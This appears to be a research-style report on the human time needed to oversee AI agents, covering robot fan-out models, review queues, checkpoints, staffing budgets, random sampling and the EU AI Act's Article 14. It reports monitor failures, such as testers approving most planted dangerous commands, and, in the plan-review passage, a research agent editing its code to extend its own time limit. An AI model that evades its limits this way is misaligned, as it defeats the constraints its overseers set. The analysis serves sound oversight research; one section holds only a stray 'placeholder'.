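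The workload should be realistic, with participants having other work to do and nobody reminding them to check. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a researcher was present throughout and had asked for correct answers, which may have encouraged more checking than usual. Anthropic's test with planted commands was more realistic in this respect, because the testers were busy coding.

Reviewers should also return for at least one more session with new runs. Hedge and colleagues left three weeks between sessions. Repeating the test after a similar gap would show whether a display still saves time once reviewers are used to it, whether they have started to trust it too much, and whether those who were fast and accurate the first time are so again.

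## How oversight time grows with the speed, length and number of agent runs

Most of the checking times reported so far are for one person and one run. At work, people start a second agent while the first is busy, and agents keep getting faster and running for longer. Robotics researchers have studied a similar problem, how many robots one person can direct, for more than twenty years. Their models need only a few measured times, so they are easy to apply to software agents, although robots and agents differ in important ways.

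### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* proposed measuring a robot's autonomy by how long its user can neglect it. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) defines this neglect time (*NT*) as the expected time a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below a threshold. Interaction time (*IT*) is the expected time a person needs to bring the robot back to peak performance. Fan-out (*FO*) is the number of robots one person can handle at once.

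Suppose a person has just finished with one robot. It won't need them again for *NT*, and each of the other robots takes up *IT*, so they can attend to *NT*/*IT* others in the meantime. Adding the original robot gives

*FO* = *NT*/*IT* + 1.

For an agent that works until it stops and then waits for review, the turn length can serve as the neglect time, and the time a person spends checking its work can serve as the interaction time. The median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, and people using HANSEL took 130 seconds to check a web agent's run. These figures give a fan-out of 45/130 + 1, or about 1.35, but this is only an illustration because they come from different agents and tasks.

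The extra third of an agent represents the additional runs a person can get through by using a second agent. With one agent, the person gets through a run every 175 seconds (45 of waiting and 130 of checking). With two, there is always a run to check, so the person gets through one every 130 seconds, or 35 percent more runs in the same time. Each agent then waits 85 seconds per cycle, and a third agent would only add more waiting.

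If agents become twice as fast but leave just as much to check, turns last 22.5 seconds and fan-out falls to about 1.17. A person overseeing one agent then saves 13 percent of the time per run, but a person overseeing two saves nothing because they were already checking without a break.

Turns of 45 minutes give a fan-out of about 22, but only if a check still takes 130 seconds. Turn length can also overestimate neglect time. An agent that goes wrong in the first minute of a 45-minute run needs a person then, but won't stop for another 44 minutes.

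Neglect time also depends on how much error the person will tolerate. Crandall and colleagues point out that a lower performance threshold allows longer neglect but worsens average performance. An overseer can therefore raise their fan-out by accepting more mistakes.

### Tests with robots and drones

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, first measured neglect time by placing a simulated robot at a random spot in a maze and timing it until it got stuck. This overestimated how long people left robots alone, because people saw dead ends coming and redirected robots early, and they set nearby goals for robots they didn't trust.

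Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time, which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or gets another command. They defined fan-out as activity time divided by interaction time, and measured it as the average number of robots in motion. This gives a lower number than the formula above, which also counts the robot the person is dealing with. In the example with 45-second turns, on average only 0.35 agents are running, because agents spend most of their time waiting for review.

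To test the equation, Olsen and Wood had eight people race for prize money, each steering up to 18 simulated robots through mazes. They couldn't time interaction directly, since most of it is thinking, so they calculated it as activity time divided by fan-out. The three types of robot, from simple to clever, had the same controls, so the calculated interaction time should have been the same for each. People kept 1.46, 2.94 and 5.11 robots moving, and the calculated values were 3.06, 2.77 and 2.88, with no statistically significant difference. When a smaller screen forced people to scroll, the values rose by 25 to 46 percent, as expected with a worse interface.

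Another race varied the robots' speed. Multiplying speed by the number of moving robots shows how much ground they covered together:

| Robot | Speed | Average number moving | Speed × number moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 3 | 2.54 | 7.6 |
| Simple | 6 | 1.21 | 7.3 |
| Simple | 9 | 0.89 | 8.0 |
| Able to bounce off obstacles | 3 | 4.44 | 13.3 |
| Able to bounce off obstacles | 9 | 1.97 | 17.7 |
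| Able to bounce off obstacles | 15 | 1.62 | 24.3 |

Tripling the speed of the simple robots hardly increased the ground they covered, because they reached obstacles sooner and waited for help. The bouncing robots covered 1.8 times as much ground at five times the speed. Extra speed helps more when a robot can handle small problems itself, and the same is probably true of agents.

The calculated interaction time for the bouncing robots fell from 3.51 to 2.53 as fewer were moving. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into monitoring the robots and choosing one, recalling what it was doing, solving its problem, and giving it a command. Monitoring and recalling take longer with more robots. A checking time measured with one agent is therefore probably too short for someone overseeing ten.

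Crandall and colleagues tested whether measurements of individual robots could predict how well a person would manage three. They measured neglect and interaction times with 13 people, predicted how long a search would take, and had 24 other people do the search. The predictions were close in simple mazes. In complex mazes, people finished much faster than predicted when most of their robots needed frequent guidance. These people spread the robots over the maze and ignored any that had no target nearby. People with too many agents may also cope by neglecting the ones that seem less important.

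The basic formula assumes that a person attends to each robot as soon as it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a drone spends waiting (*WT*):

*FO* = *NT*/(*IT* + *WT*) + 1.

A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. In one simulation, 12 people each supervised four drones for two half-hour sessions. Interaction time averaged 81.5 seconds, time waiting in a queue averaged 35.0 seconds, and time waiting for the operator to notice averaged 263.7 seconds. Including the waits lowered the predicted number of drones one operator could handle by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the display. The drop was smallest with a system that armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

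One display suggested ways to avoid busy periods, but its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed their attention. Only three people used each display, so the comparison is weak, but it suggests that tools that give overseers another task may distract them from oversight.

With 45-minute turns and 130-second checks, an unnoticed wait of five minutes per run would reduce fan-out, the number of agents one person can oversee, from about 22 to about 7. If a coding agent has finished, the wait wastes only the agent's time, and an alert can shorten it. An agent that is doing the wrong thing without detecting it won't send an alert, and like an unattended drone, it can do more damage the longer it goes unnoticed.

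Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, also found that the two most common older models overestimated fan-out. They attribute this to the models' use of neglect time, which conflates how long a robot can work alone with how long its user thinks it can. The larger the gap between the two, the further fan-out falls below its potential. For example, a developer who checks an agent every minute gains little from its ability to work safely for 45 minutes. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, adds that people can handle more agents by commanding them in groups, but then see less of each agent and have less control over it.

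### Faster runs and longer runs

A faster agent produces the same material in less time, so the check stays the same while neglect time shrinks. A longer run gives the person more free time but usually also leaves more to check. If checking time is a fixed multiple *k* of turn length, then *IT* = *k* × *NT* and

*FO* = 1/*k* + 1.

Turn length has dropped out. If a 45-second turn takes 130 seconds to check and a 45-minute turn takes 130 minutes, fan-out is 1.35 for both. Many checks probably fall between the two extremes, with a fixed part for remembering the task and opening the right page, and another part that grows with the run. The last column below assumes about 119 seconds plus a quarter of the turn length:

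| Turn length | Fan-out if a check always takes 130 seconds | Fan-out if checking time is proportional | Fan-out if only part of it grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 10 minutes | 5.6 | 1.35 | 3.2 |
| 45 minutes | 21.8 | 1.35 | 4.4 |

The last column stays below 5 however long the turns get. Whether long runs let people supervise more agents therefore depends on how much the checking time grows with the length of the run.

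A person who read every line an agent wrote would have little time to oversee a second agent. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a study of developers who run several coding agents, cites an estimate that agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. At those rates, a person needs 3.5 to 10 minutes to read what an agent writes in one minute, which gives a fan-out of 1.1 to 1.3 at any turn length. The estimate is second-hand, but its reading time of 1.5 to 3 seconds per line is similar to the one to four seconds that each extra line of rules added in the alien experiments.

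Agents also spend time searching and running tests, so they produce less to read per minute of running. Even so, one researcher whom Suh and colleagues interviewed ran agents for 5 to 30 minutes and then needed 30 minutes to an hour to understand what they had done. That gives a fan-out of between 1.1 and 2.

The most useful measurement would be how review time changes with the size of the work at a fixed detection rate. A result such as "20 seconds plus 2 seconds per changed line" would show which column of the table comes closest.

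### Why reviews pile up before the reviewer is fully busy

Fan-out treats time as if it could be divided neatly, but agents finish at irregular moments and some checks take much longer than others. Queueing theory deals with this. If runs arrive at a rate *a* and each takes *s* to check on average, the reviewer's load is

*L* = *a* × *s*.

Twenty runs an hour at 130 seconds each come to 2,600 seconds of checking in a 3,600-second hour, a load of 72 percent. Above 100 percent, the backlog grows for as long as the work keeps coming. Long delays begin well before that. If runs arrive independently at random, the average wait before a check begins is

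*s* × *L*/(1 − *L*) × (1 + *C*²)/2,

where *C* is the standard deviation of checking times divided by their mean. With *C* = 1 and checks of 130 seconds, the waits are:

| Runs per hour | Load | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 51% | 2 minutes |
| 22 | 79% | 8 minutes |
| 25 | 90% | 20 minutes |
| 27 | 98% | 85 minutes |

Going from 25 to 27 runs an hour, an increase of only 8 percent, makes the wait four times as long. A reviewer can't use a quiet ten minutes to check future runs, so that time is lost, while a burst of runs creates a backlog that the reviewer can clear only when they have time to spare. Clearing ten extra runs would take about 44 minutes at 14 runs an hour, but nearly four hours at 25.

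The term with *C* accounts for variation in checking times. If every check took the same time, *C* would be zero and the waits would be half as long. Real checking times include a few very long ones, which can push *C* above 1 and make the other runs wait longer.

When agents stop until their user has checked their work, the review queue can't grow forever, because they produce nothing new while they wait. The queue can keep growing when new work arrives whether or not the reviewer has caught up, for example from scheduled agents or from a whole team's agents.

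A very busy reviewer may also do worse work. Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier studies in which people who were busy more than 70 percent of the time performed significantly worse. With 130-second checks, a reviewer reaches 70 percent at about 19 runs an hour, although 27 would fit. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found evidence in simulations that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity (*Beyond Robot Fan-Out*).

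Reviewers who fall behind can easily catch up by spending less time on each check. At 25 runs an hour, cutting the average check from 130 to 65 seconds halves the load and shortens the average wait from 20 minutes to less than one. Everyone can see that the queue is gone, but it may take weeks to discover the errors that shorter checks miss.

### Checkpoints during a run

Checking a long run part-way through can catch an error before the agent builds on it, but each check takes time even when nothing is wrong. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) works out when such checks save time.

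Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people use three existing agents for tasks such as planning a trip or editing an image. People typically checked whether the final result looked right. If it didn't, they went through the steps from the beginning to find the problem, told the agent what to change at the first wrong step, and waited while it redid everything from there. The researchers call this the confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo cycle. Seven of the eight people disliked having to wait until the end to check, but one also said they would rather do the task themselves than check every step.

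Their model assumes that each step is right with some probability and that after one wrong step everything that follows is wrong too. Suppose the person has verified everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. If every step has the same probability *p* of being right and takes the same time to handle, the expected time to the end of the task is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *c* + *p*^(*j* − *i*) × *V*(*j*) + Σ *p*^(*m* − *i* − 1) × (1 − *p*) × [(*m* − *i*)*d* + *f* + (*j* − *m* + 1)*r* + *V*(*m* − 1)],

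with the sum running over every possible first wrong step *m*, from *i* + 1 to *j*. Here *c* is the time to confirm the result, *d* the time to inspect one step, *f* the time to explain the correction, and *r* the time the agent takes to redo one step. *V*(*i*) is the shortest expected time from step *i* to the end, which means the smallest *T*(*i*, *j*) over all choices of *j*. The term with *V*(*j*) covers the case where everything was right. The last term in the brackets is *V*(*m* − 1) because the agent may get the corrected step wrong again.

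The model starts at the last step, which always gets a check, and works backwards to find the best next checkpoint from each earlier step. An example with 12 image-editing steps shows the trade-off. Zhou and colleagues assume 10 seconds to confirm, 3 to inspect a step and 10 for the agent to redo one. Compare a single check at the end with checks after steps 4, 8 and 12:

- If step 1 is wrong, the early check saves the agent from redoing eight steps. That is 80 seconds, for 20 seconds of extra confirming.
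- If step 12 is wrong, the agent has to redo one step either way. The person spends 20 seconds more on confirming and 24 seconds less on finding the error.

In a simulated 16-step task, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step when each step was right 70 percent of the time or less. At 99 percent, a single check at the end was best. Steps that were more likely to fail got more checks, and the checks were further apart when confirmation took longer.

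Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedules on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played the cooking game Overcooked. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with checkpoints and once with a check only at the end. Checkpoints cut the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or 13.5 percent, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. They saved about 29 percent of the time when the error came early and 2 percent when it came in the middle, but added 4.5 percent when it came late.

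Each confirmation took 38 percent less time with checkpoints, since people only had to consider the latest steps. This is some of the best evidence that a check takes longer when it covers more of a run.

The 13.5 percent saving is in total time, most of which the agent spent running. Across both conditions, people spent an average of 32 seconds confirming and 22 seconds diagnosing, and the agent ran for 196 seconds. Checkpoints increased the time spent confirming and saved time mainly because less work had to be redone. Participants had nothing else to do. Someone working on another task would have to switch back to the agent at every checkpoint, and the model doesn't account for that switching.

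The test also favoured checkpoints because it compared only runs that contained an error. At the step accuracies used to plan the schedules, about a third of runs would have no errors, and checkpoints can only make those runs longer. A better agent would complete more runs without an error, but even with 99 percent accuracy per step, it would have only a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps without one. Long runs may therefore still need checkpoints when short runs no longer do.

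A bigger weakness is the assumption that people always recognise a wrong result. In the first study, participants failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials. If they miss one at a checkpoint, the model still counts every step up to that checkpoint as correct, so a later diagnosis would start in the wrong place. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that time isn't the only concern, and suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

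### Stepping in while an agent is running

A person who suspects a problem between checkpoints can stop the agent in about a second, but needs longer to understand what it was doing. In the drone experiment, operators could select a drone with one click, but then took an average of 81.5 seconds to send it a solution. Cummings and Mitchell could not tell how much of that time operators spent reorienting themselves, because mouse movements showed when they turned to a drone but not when they understood its situation.

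Crandall and colleagues found that a robot's performance can keep falling while its operator catches up, so the operator has to return before performance reaches the lowest acceptable level. Similarly, a driver who takes over from an automated car has a hand on the wheel before they have taken in the traffic. Most software agents are easier to take over because a person can pause them before reading the trace, whereas a car or drone keeps moving. But pausing doesn't undo an email or a payment, and some jobs, such as moving a database, are dangerous to leave half finished.

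A pause also can't help until somebody notices the problem. Drones in the experiment waited unnoticed for more than three times as long as operators spent dealing with them. An agent that acts every five seconds would take about 50 actions in 264 seconds, and an agent twice as fast would take about 100. Faster agents can therefore do more damage before a person steps in, even if people react as quickly as before.

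People may need less time to step in when a web agent goes wrong. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports intervention times of 23.9 and 13.8 seconds. Those figures probably exclude the time people spent watching. Participants who used one of the agents, CowPilot, were neutral on whether it saved them time.

### Several coding agents at once

placeholder

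## How much oversight the available time allows

A company that runs agents has limited working hours for checking them. To work out what those hours will cover, it needs to estimate how many actions need a check, how long a check takes and what share of the faults a reviewer catches. These estimates are rough, but good enough to rule out some policies.

### A million actions a day

Anthropic estimated that irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, make up 0.8 percent of the actions agents take through its API, the service that connects customers' software to Claude. At that rate, a company whose agents take a million actions a day would have 8,000 irreversible actions to check each day.

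A check might take 30 seconds, since people in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues took between 16 and 39 seconds to approve or refuse an action. It might also take 150 seconds, which is closer to the time people spent checking a web agent's finished run.

The table assumes that reviewers spend 70 percent of an eight-hour day on checks, or 5.6 hours, because busier people tend to perform worse:

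| What people check | Time per check | Hours per day | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 actions | 30 seconds | 8,333 | about 1,490 |
| 8,000 irreversible actions | 30 seconds | 67 | 12 |
| 8,000 irreversible actions | 150 seconds | 333 | 60 |
| 8,000 irreversible actions | 525 seconds | 1,167 | about 210 |

The last row uses the average time people took with the requirements list that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested. People using the list caught 65 percent of wrong answers. A company with this many agents could plausibly employ 12 reviewers, and perhaps 60 if the actions were valuable enough, but it would not employ 1,490.

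The 0.8 percent figure is a weak basis for any particular company's budget. Claude made the estimate from individual actions, nearly half of them in software engineering, and Anthropic could not always tell real work from tests. An agent that answers customers' emails does something irreversible every time it replies. If 5 percent of the million actions were irreversible, checking each one for even 30 seconds would take 417 hours a day.

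The hours also don't measure how many faults the reviewers catch. If one irreversible action in 1,000 is faulty, there are eight faults a day. Reviewers who catch 65 percent of faults would find about five of them, while reviewers who catch 13.6 percent, the rate in Anthropic's test with planted commands, would find about one.

### Checking a random sample

A company with fewer reviewers could check actions picked at random. If a share *f* of all actions has a certain fault, and reviewers catch a share *D* of the faulty actions they see, then each check has a chance *fD* of exposing the fault. The chance that *n* checks expose it at least once is

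1 − (1 − *fD*)^*n*.

For a 95 percent chance, the company needs

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *fD*) ≈ 3 / (*fD*).

If the fault affects one action in 1,000, the numbers are:

| Detection rate | Actions to check | Hours at 30 seconds each | Hours at 150 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | about 3,000 | 25 | 125 |
| 65% | about 4,600 | 38 | 192 |
| 13.6% | about 22,000 | 184 | 918 |

The middle row is optimistic, because people reached 65 percent in an experiment where checks averaged nearly nine minutes. At that pace, 4,600 checks would take about 670 hours. Also, two thirds of the answers in the experiment were wrong, and people catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare.

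The formula assumes that the company picks actions to check independently and at random, that the fault rate stays constant, and that reviewers are equally likely to catch any faulty action. The last assumption is the most doubtful. Suppose reviewers always recognise 65 percent of fault types and never recognise the rest. About 3,000 checks would be enough to find a fault of a recognisable type, but reviewers would miss the other types however many actions they checked.

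Reviewers may prefer to sample whole runs, since an action is hard to judge out of context. But if all the faulty actions come from one run in 1,000, the company has to check about 4,600 runs instead of 4,600 actions, which takes far longer.

Sampling can reveal a recurring fault, which developers can then fix, but it prevents very little harm in the meantime. On a day with 1,000 faulty actions, reviewers who check 4,600 actions will see about five of the faulty ones and catch three. If they also reject 1 percent of the good actions, they will raise 46 false alarms, which somebody will also have to investigate.

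The company could spread the work out by checking 460 actions a day, which would take less than four hours at 30 seconds each. It would then need ten days to reach a 95 percent chance of finding the fault, and its agents would take about 10,000 faulty actions in that time. Random sampling is a poor defence against rare disasters, because the sample rises to 460,000 actions for a fault that affects one in 100,000.

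### What each way of saving time gives up

| Response | What it saves | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Check only irreversible actions | 99.2% of checks in the example | Harm that builds up through reversible steps |
| Review plans instead of steps | All but one decision per run | Departures from the plan |
| Check a random sample | As many checks as the company chooses | Nearly all individual faults |
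| Let agents stop and ask | Checks on actions the agent is sure about | Mistakes the agent is sure about |
| Use AI to help with review | Most routine checks | Faults that both the AI and the reviewer overlook |
| Slow the agent or batch its work | Checks per day, or time spent switching between tasks | Nothing extra if slowed, but early errors if batched |

A reviewer who checks only irreversible actions often still needs to know what happened earlier. In the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues, copying the private data into a file was reversible, and the email that would have sent it out looked harmless by itself. A reviewer would have to look at the earlier steps, which makes a 30-second check less realistic.

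Something also has to pick out the irreversible actions from the million. If an automated filter misses 10 percent of them, 800 go ahead unchecked. If it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the reversible ones, reviewers have to check those 9,920 as well as the 7,200 irreversible ones it caught, for a total of 17,120. At 30 seconds per check, the daily work rises from 67 to 143 hours, even though reviewers see fewer of the irreversible actions.

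Reviewing every plan can take more time than checking every irreversible action, if each check takes 150 seconds. If each run has one plan and 100 actions, a million actions come with 10,000 plans, which take 417 hours to review. Longer runs reduce this time because there are fewer plans for the same number of actions. People seem to read the plans, since Claude Code users reject 39 percent of them.

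However, an agent can depart from a good plan. Passi and Singh describe The AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana AI. When its experiments exceeded their time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A reviewer could not have foreseen this from a plan to run the experiments within the limit. Agents also revise their plans for good reasons, and three participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to see more clearly what had changed. A company that relies on reviewing plans therefore needs to review them again when they change.

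The timing of human review may matter more than reviewers' skill at fixing mistakes. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight strategies for agents that operate a computer, in which the choice of strategy affected how often users were exposed to problematic actions more than it affected their ability to correct those actions.

Agents that stop to ask can direct people's attention to doubtful actions. If an agent asks about 1 percent of its actions, and those contain half of its mistakes, a reviewer who answers the questions will find mistakes 50 times as often as one who checks at random. Nobody will see the other half, because the agent doesn't recognise them. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. That suggests it has some sense of when it is unsure, but Anthropic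 concedes that it may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments. Each question also interrupts someone, so two of Grunde-McLaughlin's participants wanted agents to ask all their questions at once.

AI can save far more time by clearing routine actions. If it clears 90 percent of the 8,000 irreversible actions, people have 800 left to review, and the same 12 reviewers could spend five minutes on each instead of 30 seconds. But they would not see any of the faults among the actions the AI cleared.

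Having a person review the same actions as an automated check may add little. In Anthropic's test, the automated check blocked 800 dangerous commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 of the 116 that it missed. That is about 5 percent, compared with the 13.6 percent of all dangerous commands that testers refused. Using both would have raised the detection rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The commands that the automated check missed seem to have been harder for people too, so a company can't assume that the two will make different mistakes.

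The company could slow its agents until its reviewers can keep up. With 67 hours of review time a day and 150 seconds per check, reviewers can check 1,600 irreversible actions, the number expected among 200,000 actions in total. To get down to that level, the company would have to cut its agents' activity by 80 percent. Few companies would accept that for every task, given that business customers who switched to Anthropic's automated check complete about 25 percent more pull requests (sets of code changes that developers submit for review). Some of that difference may reflect which customers chose to switch.

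Batching reviews keeps the agents running and lets people review related actions together. If a reviewer spends 30 of the 150 seconds remembering the task, ten actions from the same run take 1,230 seconds to review together instead of 1,500 separately, or 18 percent less. But irreversible actions have to wait for the review, and the agent may build on an early mistake before anyone sees it.

The company also has to choose between many quick checks and fewer careful ones. In 67 hours, its reviewers can give all 8,000 irreversible actions 30 seconds each or give 1,600 of them 150 seconds each. Suppose the quick checks catch 13.6 percent of faults and the careful ones 65 percent. Those rates come from other tasks and speeds, so this is only an illustration:

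- Quick checks of all 8,000 catch 13.6 percent of the faults.
- Careful checks of 1,600 picked at random catch 13 percent.
- Careful checks of 1,600 catch 32.5 percent if an automated filter has placed half of the faults among them.

Careful checks are therefore no improvement if the company picks which actions to check at random, but they become much more useful once it has some idea where the faults are.

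### Being able to intervene

Anthropic argues that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters" and doesn't require people to approve every action. It advises governments against requiring such approval, which it expects to create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The staffing estimate and the test results support this advice, since a million approvals a day would take about 1,490 people and the testers approved most of the dangerous commands. Experienced users interrupt agents more often, which Anthropic sees as a sign that they are still paying attention.

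Passi and Singh reply that a pause button is useless unless people can tell what the agent has done and when to pause it. They say people must understand the system, see what it is doing and be able to control its behavior before they can intervene effectively. They found that developers of agents tend to focus on the intervention itself, partly because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than giving people a usable account of the agent's work.

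Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and it acknowledges that software is unusually easy to test and review. Passi and Singh accept that agents lose much of their practical value if people have to review every action. Their disagreement with Anthropic is over how much information and time people need to count as able to intervene.

### Whether oversight wears people out

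Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing current agents makes people worse at overseeing them. They build on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more work a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is for the rare case the machine can't handle.

Training could make this worse. A tired person may approve an agent's confident summary without reading it properly. If developers treat that approval as a sign of success and train on it, the agent learns to produce more summaries that people approve without much thought. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, training on human approval made errors harder to notice, which suggests the danger is realistic.

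The evidence that people lose skills is less direct. Much of it comes from other kinds of automation, from people writing essays with chatbots and from users' own accounts, none of which measures how an agent overseer's detection rate changes over months. People might also adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues respond that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. The difference is important, but people may still improve with feedback, as participants in the Python experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues seemed to.

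Mitchell and colleagues propose breaks, shared shifts, regular practice without AI, and rules that stop people from approving work they benefit from. These measures take time. If each reviewer spent half a day a week practising without AI, the team of 12 would need one or two more people.

They also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, which would take little time. One planted error for every 50 real actions adds 160 checks a day, or 80 minutes at 30 seconds each. If reviewers caught 65 percent, the company could estimate their detection rate to within about 7 percentage points after a single day. Reviewers might also become more alert because they would see errors more often. However, managers could use the results to monitor and punish employees, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that measuring oversight this way is a form of workplace surveillance.

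### Verification as a scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that human verification will limit how much value an economy gets from agents. In their model, the cost of verifying a task is

*w* × *t* / *S*,

where *w* is the expert's pay, *S* is the expert's experience and *t* is the time until it becomes clear whether the result was right. That can be milliseconds for an error in a program or years for an investment. It is not the same as oversight time, because a person can spend five minutes checking an investment and remain responsible for it for years. Experience lowers the cost only if pay rises more slowly. An expert with twice the experience and three times the pay costs 50 percent more.

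A task is safe to hand to an agent if the agent is cheaper than a person and verification costs less than the company is willing to pay. As computing gets cheaper, more tasks meet the first condition, but not necessarily the second. Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the difference between the share of tasks that agents can do affordably and the share that people can verify affordably. They expect the gap to widen, partly because agents are taking over the junior work through which people become experts.

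The staffing example shows why a company might deploy agents without checking them. If reviewers cost $60 an hour, a 150-second check costs $2.50. If one action in 1,000 is faulty and reviewers catch 65 percent of faults, the check pays for itself only when the average fault costs more than about $3,850. A deleted customer database could easily cost that much, but a wrong pizza order would not. If customers bear half of the damage, the company has a financial reason to check only when the average fault does more than about $7,700 in total damage. This difference between the company's losses and the total damage is the best argument for making companies liable for what their agents do.

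The model's weakness is that it makes verification scarce partly by definition. Once a check becomes measurable, such as a test that a program has to pass, the model counts it as execution instead of verification. The checking left for people is therefore always the hard part, however much becomes automatic. The model also doesn't estimate how many hours that part will take. In an experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, training made an AI model's correct solutions quicker to judge, which suggests that verification can get faster too.

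Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the two may share blind spots. People may have the same blind spots, since Anthropic's testers also did badly on the commands that its automated check missed. That is a good reason to test combinations of reviewers, including human ones. According to MIT Sloan, Catalini doesn't expect limits on AI's use to survive competition, and advises governments to encourage investment in monitoring tools and human involvement where needed.

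### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and some areas of education. An agent that ranks job applicants could fall under this duty, while one that looks for apartments probably wouldn't. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

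- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it safely.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026, so Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

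Article 14 sets no minimum time per check, maximum workload or required detection rate. Its only number applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, migration, border and asylum work. Two independent reviewers who each catch 65 percent of errors would together catch 88 percent, using twice as much human time. If each caught 13.6 percent, together they would catch only 25 percent. Both totals would be lower if the reviewers tended to miss the same errors.

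No other standard appears to fill this gap for agents, though the Commission's planned guidelines on applying the Act could. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests, ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button and trained overseers, but it would not have revealed that Anthropic's testers missed 86 percent of dangerous commands.

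*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the duty to keep people aware of overreliance is also hard to enforce, and that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and working conditions contribute to overreliance. Awareness may not help much, since urging people to pay attention made no difference in Mackworth's vigilance experiments.

At the company with 8,000 irreversible actions a day, one trained reviewer with a stop button can check 672 of them at 30 seconds each, or about 8 percent. Regulators would have to decide whether that counts as effective oversight. That decision would be easier if companies had to report the number of checks, the time spent on them and the share of planted errors that reviewers caught.
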